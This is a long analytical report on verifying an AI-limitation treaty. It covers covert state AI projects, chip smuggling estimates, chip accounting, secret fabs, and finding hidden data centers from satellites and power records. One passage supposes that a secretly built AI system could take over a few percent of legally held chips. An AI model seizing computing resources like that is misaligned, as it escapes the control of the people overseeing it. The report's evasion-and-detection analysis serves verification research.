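The estimate comes from a model with several parts, and a supplement on covert projects sets out the assumptions. The supplement starts with the supply of chips, assuming that China competently diverts them from a year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. Under those assumptions, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence range) before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before any adjustment for later discovery.

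A project with fewer chips would do research more slowly because it could run fewer experiments, smaller training runs and fewer copies of its AI researchers. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of open questions published the day after the scenario, gives a best guess that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.) The slowdown is less than tenfold, presumably because some of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run, depends less on the number of chips.

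The last factor is the chance of being caught. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post that collects criticism of the scenario, a member of the team wrote that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team member put the chance of such a project reaching "TED-AI" undetected before 2040 at around 10%. TED-AI is the group's term for a system that outperforms top human experts at essentially all intellectual work. The team member also put the chance of the deal collapsing or badly degrading by then at about 50%, which makes that outcome about five times as likely.

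One reader of the scenario was baffled that a covert project would take more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when the leading companies are only about a year away from it at the start of the pause if there is no deal. The AI Futures Project answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

The answer can be roughly checked by extending the rule of thumb to larger gaps. If each tenfold cut in computing makes research six times slower, a project's speed varies as its computing raised to the power 0.78 (the base-10 logarithm of 6). A project with 30 times less computing would then take about 14 years over one year's work. This is close to the group's figure, but the range is wide:

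| Computing gap | If a tenfold cut means 3.5 times slower | If it means 6 times slower | If it means 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 30 times less | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 200 times less | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |

(The last row compares the 500,000 hidden chips with all the chips that the scenario has working on AI research, about half of the 200 million.)

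The number of hidden chips matters a good deal. The covert project in the cheating branch has only a third of the supplement's median of 1.5 million chips. If the thirtyfold gap is based on that smaller number, a project with the median number would face a tenfold gap and need about six years, well within the life of the deal.

How close the leaders are to superintelligence when governments sign matters just as much. The figures in the table are for work that would have taken the leaders a year. If the two governments signed when the leaders were three months from superintelligence, 14 years would become three and a half. So the longer governments wait to agree, the fewer hidden chips it takes to endanger the agreement.

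The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better training methods. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^27 FLOP, or 80,000 H100e running for a year, would require about 9,000 H100e running for a year after two years of gains and 330 after five. This is the main reason a significant quantity for AI could not stay fixed as the nuclear ones have.

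The yearly gain may now be more than threefold, but the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that models began improving faster on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on the fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line. Several things changed in that period, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing used for each answer. The last would not help a project that is short of chips.

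A covert project could also look for better methods itself, and small experiments may be enough for much of that work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had come up with about half of them using fewer than 8 H100e, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. One server of eight H100s could do that much computation in less than four days, and State B's 10,000 chips could do it about 345 times a day.

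Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Taken alone, Barnett's result suggests that hidden research would be easy and that any significant quantity would be extremely small.

Barnett's evidence is limited because it covers innovations that succeeded, and for each of them researchers tried other ideas that failed. Scher notes that practitioners see many promising ideas stop working at larger scale, and cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with the amount of computing. A state with a few servers could therefore generate many ideas but would struggle to tell which ones would work at larger scale. A test at 10^24 FLOP, which may or may not be large enough, takes 1,000 H100e a month and 10,000 H100e three days, so a project with 10,000 chips could test its ideas as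 well as generate them.

Scher writes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips slows research, and that earlier studies disagree. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question how much software progress would slow without large experiments. A plan that limits algorithms by limiting such experiments depends on the answer.

A comparison with *AI 2027*, the same group's 2025 scenario, suggests that the estimate of more than a decade depends heavily on the hidden project not receiving a stream of better algorithms. By one reader's count, the fictional company in that scenario used about 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop a superintelligent system. At 40% efficiency, 500,000 H100e would need a little over six years to do that much computation. If methods also improved threefold every year, the same hardware would do the equivalent in under two and a half years. The comparison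 is crude, since the FLOP figure comes from a story and leaves out the research needed to know what to train.

### Stolen and openly released models

A covert project could start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. An expensive training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can continue the training. The draft treaty limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100e could perform in about seven hours. Anyone can download openly released weights. State B's government could also order its own companies to hand over a copy of their best private weights, so it would need spies only to get private foreign models.

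Plan A therefore focuses heavily on protecting weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centers would have outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives as they left. In the scenario, the two countries pause until they trust these protections, and they resume in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the date could slip without harming the plan. But the plan does need both sides to agree eventually on whether anyone can still steal weights. Otherwise, each would have to assume that the other's hidden chips were running the best legal models.

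A covert project could also learn from the legal models without stealing them. In the scenario, these models are available to people all over the world, so the project could ask one of them huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This takes fewer resources than discovering the same abilities independently, and the AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit how much a project could gain from it. Monitoring queries would make distillation harder, though a government could spread its questions over many innocent-looking accounts.

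The models a state already has when it signs the agreement are the hardest to take back. Protecting future weights does not affect a copy that State B made the month before signing. The covert project in *AI 2040* therefore starts near the frontier at the time and has to find a way beyond it.

### AI systems as the researchers

In older thinking about secret programs, scientists are a bottleneck. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can push frontier AI forward, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when some of them disappear. AI systems that do research would remove that constraint. Scher expects them to do much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and notes that they are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than people.

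This does not overturn the Plan A estimate, because the sixfold slowdown already assumes that AI systems do the research. Those systems need chips, so a project with few chips can run few of them. The team member who gave the 10% figure says a covert project would struggle to use the legal models for this work undetected, because the data centers that run them check what users ask for. A copy running on hidden chips would avoid those checks, but it would compete with experiments and training for the same hardware.

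The estimate would be wrong if a small number of chips could support far more thinking than they do when running today's models. One reader of the follow-up post assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. On that very uncertain assumption, 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million simulated brains at human speed, or far fewer at a hundred times that speed. The reader thought such a project might reach superintelligence in months.

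A member of the AI Futures Project team replied to a similar argument that sudden leaps of this kind are rare at amounts of computing far below the frontier. People have long been able to think about brain-like designs but haven't succeeded, which is some evidence that the problem is hard. That reply is reasonable for human researchers but weaker for millions of AI researchers working for a decade, since nobody has yet seen what they would find. AI researchers in legal projects would also be looking for such leaps, and under Plan A they would have to publish what they found.

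### "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't"

The AI Futures Project's general answer to these objections is that "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A hidden laboratory can get a good idea from a paper, a conversation or a stolen file and copy it freely, but chips have to come from a factory. Plan A is built around that difference. Legal developers would improve their AI mainly by using more chips, which the hidden project cannot share, while regulators hold back new algorithms, which it could. The legal developers' computing power grows every year, while the hidden project's stays the same or shrinks. One reader suggested that most chips fail after about five years of use. Even if only a tenth of them failed each year, a hidden stock of 500,000 would fall to about 175,000 in a decade.

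The argument is sound as far as computing goes, but Plan A also requires developers to publish their research. The group accepts that some algorithmic progress is unavoidable and thinks publication reduces the incentive to invest in it, since rivals benefit at once. According to a comment on the scenario's discussion page, a co-author conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress. If they did it badly, the covert project could immediately use every paper they missed.

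Scher and colleagues would instead ban the research as well as limit the chips. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the total research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. A government running a covert project would ignore the ban, but it would have few outside discoveries to borrow. Inspectors would also have to police ideas and experiments run on eight chips, which are much harder to find than data centers.

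Growing the legal stock of chips also carries a risk. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because both countries could immediately turn them to dangerous research if the agreement failed. One alternative is to limit or even dismantle chip production, which would leave fewer chips to misuse but make hidden ones more valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world with hundreds of millions of chips, but might matter a great deal if the world had stopped building them, because after a decade or so of slow progress in secret it could be ahead of everyone.

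The reader who proposed dismantling the factories disagreed, putting the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70% and arguing that a hidden AI would find little to seize in a world without huge data centers and armies of robots. But in Plan A's world, a secretly built system slightly smarter than the legal ones might take over a few percent of the legal chips and no longer need its own. Neither side has much evidence. The two positions differ on how much 100,000 hidden chips would matter and therefore imply different significant quantities, so negotiators would have to decide how much computing everyone else could keep before settling on a number.

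## Could a state set chips aside without the gap being noticed?

State B's 10,000 hidden chips all came from factories, so State A could learn of them through chip accounting without finding the building where B keeps them. But A would need figures precise enough to show a shortfall of 10,000 in a total of many millions.

### Counting production

A frontier AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a process called advanced packaging. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and does most of the packaging. Only three firms make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

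The research group Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most logic dies go into phones and other products, so a secret order for AI dies could go unnoticed among them. Memory and packaging are much better checks because they have few other large buyers. An H100 needs five working stacks of memory, so if the memory firms shipped 50 million stacks and Nvidia reported making 9 million H100s, 5 million stacks would be unaccounted for.

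Chips differ in how much memory they use, and months can pass between making a component and selling the chip. Epoch AI estimates component use from chip sales, so it shifts each quarter's figures to account for this delay and adjusts for unsold chips at Nvidia and AMD.

### Subtracting the chips with known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten applied chip accounting to Epoch AI's totals, which run to the end of 2025.

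| | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owner | 15.7 |
| Left over | 4.5 |
| of which attributed to China | 1.12 |
| of which other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |

The units Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are H100-equivalents (H100e). Inspectors may have fewer physical chips to find, because a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, counts as about 2.5 H100e. A million missing H100e could be only 400,000 B200s.

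A chip can also count as "traced" without anyone having located it. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the likely companies, checks the result against their capital spending, and converts it into chips. This is a reasonable way to estimate who bought the chips, but it doesn't involve seeing them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total, or 3 million H100e.

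The next step is to subtract chips that have broken. There are no good public figures on how often chips fail, so a state could exaggerate its losses. Suppose State B owns 2 million chips and reports that 5% of them fail each year when the true figure is 3%. It could remove 40,000 working chips from its accounts every year. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to see the dead chips and checking their serial numbers.

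The number of untraced chips is roughly the most that anyone could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace much of the 4.5 million and leave about a million, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is based on their judgment rather than a calculation. The untraced total is also a small difference between two large estimates, so an error of 5% in the production estimate alone would change it by a million.

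The limit also fails if chips are no longer with the owners named in the records. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, may be an example. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No one has proved where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model of smuggling includes the possibility that none reached China.

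Even the optimistic estimate leaves a million H100e unaccounted for, more than twelve times the 80,000 that could break the loosest proposed training cap within a year. Chip accounting at today's precision could stop a state from hiding a frontier-scale industry, but it could not show that the state is keeping to any of the proposed caps.

### Bringing the figures up to date

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted China's computing by source and helps to correct the table. The newsletter estimated that by early 2026 China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000, for a total of about 1.8 million inside the country. Chinese companies could use another million or so through data centers abroad, which other governments would have to declare under an agreement.

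Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million for China is much lower, apparently for two reasons. It covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so it leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, which ChinaTalk credits with about 200,000 H100e. It also seems to leave out smuggled chips. Elsewhere Epoch AI describes almost 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling as a quarter of what China bought legally or made, which implies that those legal purchases and domestic chips total a little over 1.1 million, close to its estimate. If the estimate does leave out smuggled chips, most of them are probably among the 3.36 million that the table lists under other owners.

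The counts are also a year old. The world's stock would have to slightly more than double every year to reach the 200 million H100e that Plan A assumes for the start of 2029. At that rate, it would now be around 40 million. If analysts still couldn't trace 22% of it, the untraced part would have grown to about 9 million.

### What smugglers have managed

The United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the ban. The number of chips they have smuggled is the best available test of how well anyone tracks chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about 3% of the world's stock, reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

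Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe twelve cases involving about 282,000 H100e, and two of those cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90% of that amount. Epoch AI reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then divided it by the share of smuggling it thinks has been uncovered.

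The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. If 100,000 H100e in the known cases reached China and that share is 25%, the total is 400,000. At 10% it is a million, and at 80% it is 125,000. Epoch AI uses 25% as its median and treats 10% to 80% as plausible. It based this choice partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier deals. Its median estimate of the total is about 530,000 H100e.

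The other method counts sales inside China. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and estimates that roughly 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. At middle values, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 smuggled chips for the year. Over both years, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI blended the two results, giving more weight to the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities.

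Other estimates are broadly similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk's cumulative figure of 452,000 H100e is well inside Epoch AI's range. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on that same estimate. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case, so one more indictment could easily change the estimates again.

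Searches of trade records have confirmed far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Sellers bundled the chips into larger contracts and routed them through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

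At the same price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips. Together, the two sets of records would account for roughly one in a thousand of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, since it counted only chips that documents mention explicitly. Its work is more useful for showing how smugglers move chips than for estimating the total.

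A government project might leave even fewer traces. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise, and CNAS found 132 online listings. An intelligence service could buy through its own front companies without advertising. But investigators have had little money so far, and governments enforcing a major treaty would presumably spend far more. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the annual export-enforcement budget of the US agency responsible. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, which summarizes a Reuters report, American officials have hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only in selected ones already under investigation.

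### Diverting chips before a deal

The AI Futures Project estimated what China could hide through a more deliberate effort, diverting chips for a year before a deal. The published figures for Plan A look consistent only when they are all converted to the same stock of 200 million H100e.

| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario's cheating branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
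| Median, before any later detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Top of the 80% range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips left over if 98.5% are traced | 1.5% | 3 million |

Astral Codex Ten's worst case of 1.5% is about twice the median and just above the top of the 80% range. The true figure could still be higher, because there is a one-in-five chance that it lies outside that range, and perhaps half of that chance is above the top.

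Informants or inspectors might still find some of the median 1.5 million after the deal starts, so a project that survives for years would probably be smaller. The range also covers cases where the United States has suspicions but no unambiguous proof.

A ceiling of 1.4% is lower than the roughly 3% of the world's chips that smugglers have already moved, mostly because the total stock is growing. If it reaches 200 million H100e, the 660,000 smuggled through 2025 will be only 0.33% of it. At that rate of growth, more than half of all chips would be less than a year old when the deal started, so a state planning to cheat would gain most from diverting chips in the year before. Many smuggled chips may also be in ordinary Chinese data centers rather than hidden, and China could declare them if the United States agreed not to punish the buyers.

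The estimate is still probably optimistic, because it assumes American competence that does not yet exist. ChinaTalk estimates that China holds about 9% of the world's chips on its own territory. If China kept that share, it would have 18 million H100e at the start of the deal, and hiding 1.5 million would mean leaving out about one chip in twelve. American analysts would need to know the Chinese total to within 8% to notice. ChinaTalk's range for all the computing China can use today is much wider than that, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. Inspectors on the ground and access to company records would narrow the range a great deal, but nobody has tested by how much.

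### Why chips made later are easier to follow

Chips made before an agreement are hard to account for because nobody recorded their movements with a treaty in mind. A server may have passed through a distributor, a reseller and a cloud company in different countries, each with its own records and reasons to keep them private. A state would also know from the negotiations that a count was coming. The inspectors' first total would depend partly on what the state chose to declare, as it did for nuclear inspectors in North Korea in 1992.

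In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would track each new chip through manufacture, testing and packaging until workers installed it in a monitored data center. Governments would by default refuse transfers outside the system, and would halt production at any plant where chips could not be tracked. If this worked, inspectors would need to look for hidden chips only among those that existed when the agreement began.

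Inspectors would still need to watch chip factories carefully. A packaging plant that handled 10 million chips a year and reported 5% of them as defective, when only 3% were, could divert 200,000 working chips, so inspectors would have to count the rejects as closely as the finished products. They would also need to know who the real customer was, because honest production records may not be enough if a buyer is acting for someone else. CNAS notes that TSMC, which cooperates with American export controls, came under US investigation over its role in making chips for Huawei.

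New chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that exchange messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometers away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone relied on this method.

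### Secret chip factories

A state could avoid all these records by making its own chips in secret. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so even if half were faulty, State B could make 10,000 chips from roughly 330 wafers, fewer than a large commercial plant starts in a day.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because the factories required are too large and complex, and they expect that to remain true for some years. The best plants use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light and have only one commercial supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even if secret factories became practical, they would be larger and easier to find than the small clusters that inspectors would by then be looking for.

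China has shown that some of this work can be kept secret. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, summarizing a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's technology. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and was still being tested when Reuters reported on it. A working chip plant is still a long way off, since it needs many other kinds of specialized equipment, but the prototype suggests that ASML's customer list may not always reveal who can make advanced chips.

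China may also not need a secret plant, because it already has legal ones whose output foreigners cannot check. Huawei's Ascend chips come partly from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which makes them without EUV machines. ChinaTalk credits Huawei with about 700,000 H100e and estimates total domestic production at 560,000 to 1.1 million. The difference between the low and high estimates is enough to supply the covert project in Plan A's cheating branch. If SMIC set aside some of its wafers for a military customer, no foreign company would have a record of the missing chips.

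ChinaTalk considers its domestic count more reliable than its smuggling count because it could use company reports, and some of the manufacturers are preparing to sell shares and will have to publish more. That is reasonable for companies that want investors, but less reassuring if a government planned to cheat, since it could order them to stop publishing or to report less than they made.

An official total would not settle the question either. One reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, which is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to speed at training precision. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is about 200,000 higher. The gap could consist of smuggled chips that Beijing does not want to disclose, but different definitions or an error in ChinaTalk's estimate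 would explain it just as well.

China's dependence on foreign memory provides the best outside check on its chip production for now. As long as Huawei and its competitors need high-bandwidth memory from South Korean and American firms, past sales and seizures give a rough upper limit on how many high-performance chips they can finish. This check weakens as Chinese firms make more of their own memory. If China could supply its own memory before an agreement began, the United States would need inspectors inside Chinese factories to get a production total it could trust.

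## Can a hidden data center be found from outside?

If chip accounting suggests that 10,000 of State B's chips are missing, State A still has to find them. It can begin with its national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to check a treaty without the other side's help. During the Cold War, the United States used satellites to catch the Soviet Union building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was among the easiest treaty violations to see from above, so the case suggests the best that satellites can do.

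The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. A large radar deep inside a country could guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on each country's edge, facing outward. In July 1983 American analysts noticed a new one on satellite images of the Siberian forest. Its two buildings were ten stories tall and stood almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It had already been under construction for several years, and cloud and the long Arctic night had helped delay its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

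Soviet officials insisted that the station was for tracking objects in space. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms control official, conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the antenna faced the wrong way under the treaty. In April 1987, a defence magazine published a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American charge (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). Moscow stopped construction in October 1988. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

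The Americans found the radar before it could operate, which is mildly encouraging, but they took years to notice an enormous building in an empty forest. Once they did, its location and the direction it faced were enough to show the violation. A data center's exterior shows at most that the building is a data center. That would be enough to prove State B's violation, but an analyst would first have to realise that the converted factory was full of chips.

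### What a data center shows from above

A large site has to move the heat from its chips outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along a wall. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often inside its own building.

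None of the three signs is conclusive alone, because factories also have substations and hospitals also have generators. Analysts cannot see chips from above, so they infer their number from the equipment that serves the chips.

Construction is easier to see. Free satellite images are frequent enough to date most of its stages, from clearing land and laying foundations to putting up the steel frame, adding the roof and finally installing the cooling plant and substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a new data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion around August.

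Aerial photographs have also shown an AI company exceeding its permits. In 2024 the local authorities in Memphis, Tennessee, offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. Photographs taken in the spring of 2025 showed 35, and xAI removed the extra ones after complaints. A state that generates its own electricity to keep a covert data center out of the grid operator's records may also have to put turbines where a camera can see them.

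Both cases involved sites that were already publicly known. The federation's analyst thinks satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even a very large one may look too generic to identify. A converted factory is even harder to find because it involves little new construction.

Heat might reveal a hidden data center, since a disguised roof can still be warm. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026. Its resolution of 3.5 meters should be fine enough to show heat from individual buildings and cooling units. Nobody has yet published a test of whether such images can distinguish an unknown data center from other hot buildings, such as bakeries, foundries and laundries.

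### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI looks for data centers in news, company announcements, social media and other people's databases, and then uses satellite images to confirm what it has read. For example, its researchers learned from the New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After learning that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Building permits often give an exact address and the number of generators.

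To estimate a site's power, the researchers count its cooling units:

computing power draw = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

One model estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type and size and the number and diameter of its fans. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. That would cool roughly 150,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

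Epoch AI thinks an estimate of the power drawn by a site's computers is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. But the estimate depends on recognising the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had used a figure of 15%. The rise is impressive for a small research group using public sources, but it does not measure how well anyone could find a hidden site, because the database covers mostly American data centers whose owners promote them to investors and file for permits. Without published information about State B's factory, the researchers would not have known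 which county to search.

This method can miss even sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, seven times the draw of State B's cluster. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

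### Searching a whole country by computer

State A could instead have software examine every building in State B. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a classifier, an AI program that predicts from a satellite image whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of these was a university cluster.

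The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the sample. If there were only ten, a program that misses a quarter of all large data centers would still have about a 6% chance of finding every one. With a hundred, the chance would be practically zero. Four misses are also too few to show exactly where recognition fails. As far as the account shows, the sites were real data centers that nobody had tried to disguise.

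A program that never missed a data center could still fail as a search tool if it raised too many false alarms. Suppose that after analysts have removed every declared site, State B has 5 million buildings large enough to be worth checking, one of which is the hidden factory. The table shows how many innocent buildings the program would flag, and how long analysts would take to check them all at 15 minutes each.

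| Share of ordinary buildings wrongly flagged | False alarms | Analysts' time | Chance that a flagged building is the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 12,500 hours | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1,250 hours | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 125 hours | 1 in 500 |

The work in the first row would take about six people a year, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. Buying a sharp new image of each building at $1,000 would cost $50 million, also a small sum for a government that fears a secret AI project. But many of the flagged buildings will look like possible data centers to a person too, since that is why the program flagged them, and inspectors can only be sure by going inside. An agreement might allow a few dozen short-notice inspections a year, but no state would accept thousands.

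Mapping solar farms gives some idea of the effort a satellite search would take. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a project that maps solar and wind installations from satellite images, describes an earlier worldwide survey of solar power that processed 550 terabytes of images. The survey took a million hours of ordinary processor time and 20,000 hours on graphics chips, and 400 graphics chips could supply the latter in about two days. Collecting enough labelled examples from different landscapes and removing false positives were harder. Solar farms are also easier to find than hidden data centers, because they have to lie open to the sky.

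The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centers as still mostly conceptual. Clymer's test suggests it is somewhat further along for large, undisguised sites, but nobody has published a search of a whole country.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a site's appearance changes as it shrinks. They assume about 1 kilowatt for each H100e, less than the 1.4 kilowatts used to estimate that State B's factory draws 14 megawatts.

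| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nearly half of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, whose towers are often small units on the roof. A row of tall towers on the ground beside a modest building is therefore suspicious. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment is no longer much out of proportion to the building,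 and 100 H100e fit inside a 12-meter shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

Electricity records are also better for finding large data centers than small ones. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most shops and offices use much less after closing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. That is probably too low, but there are still few enough to check one at a time. Investigators would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines; the US government has identified 137 of these mines. There are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses have similar demand.

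State A could not get these records without State B's cooperation, so the agreement would have to provide for access to them. A government that controls its electricity company could also falsify them. A large enough electricity user next to the cluster would also hide its load. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* mentions an aluminium smelter in Bahrain that uses 1.6 gigawatts, and State B's cluster would add less than 1% to that.

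Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody tries to hide them, sites of 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable, primarily by satellite, and smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

These limits are rough. The figure of 10,000 relies on a single piece of public research, by Clymer, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 therefore mainly reflects how little anyone has tested, and the true limit for a government that hides its data center carefully could be higher or lower.

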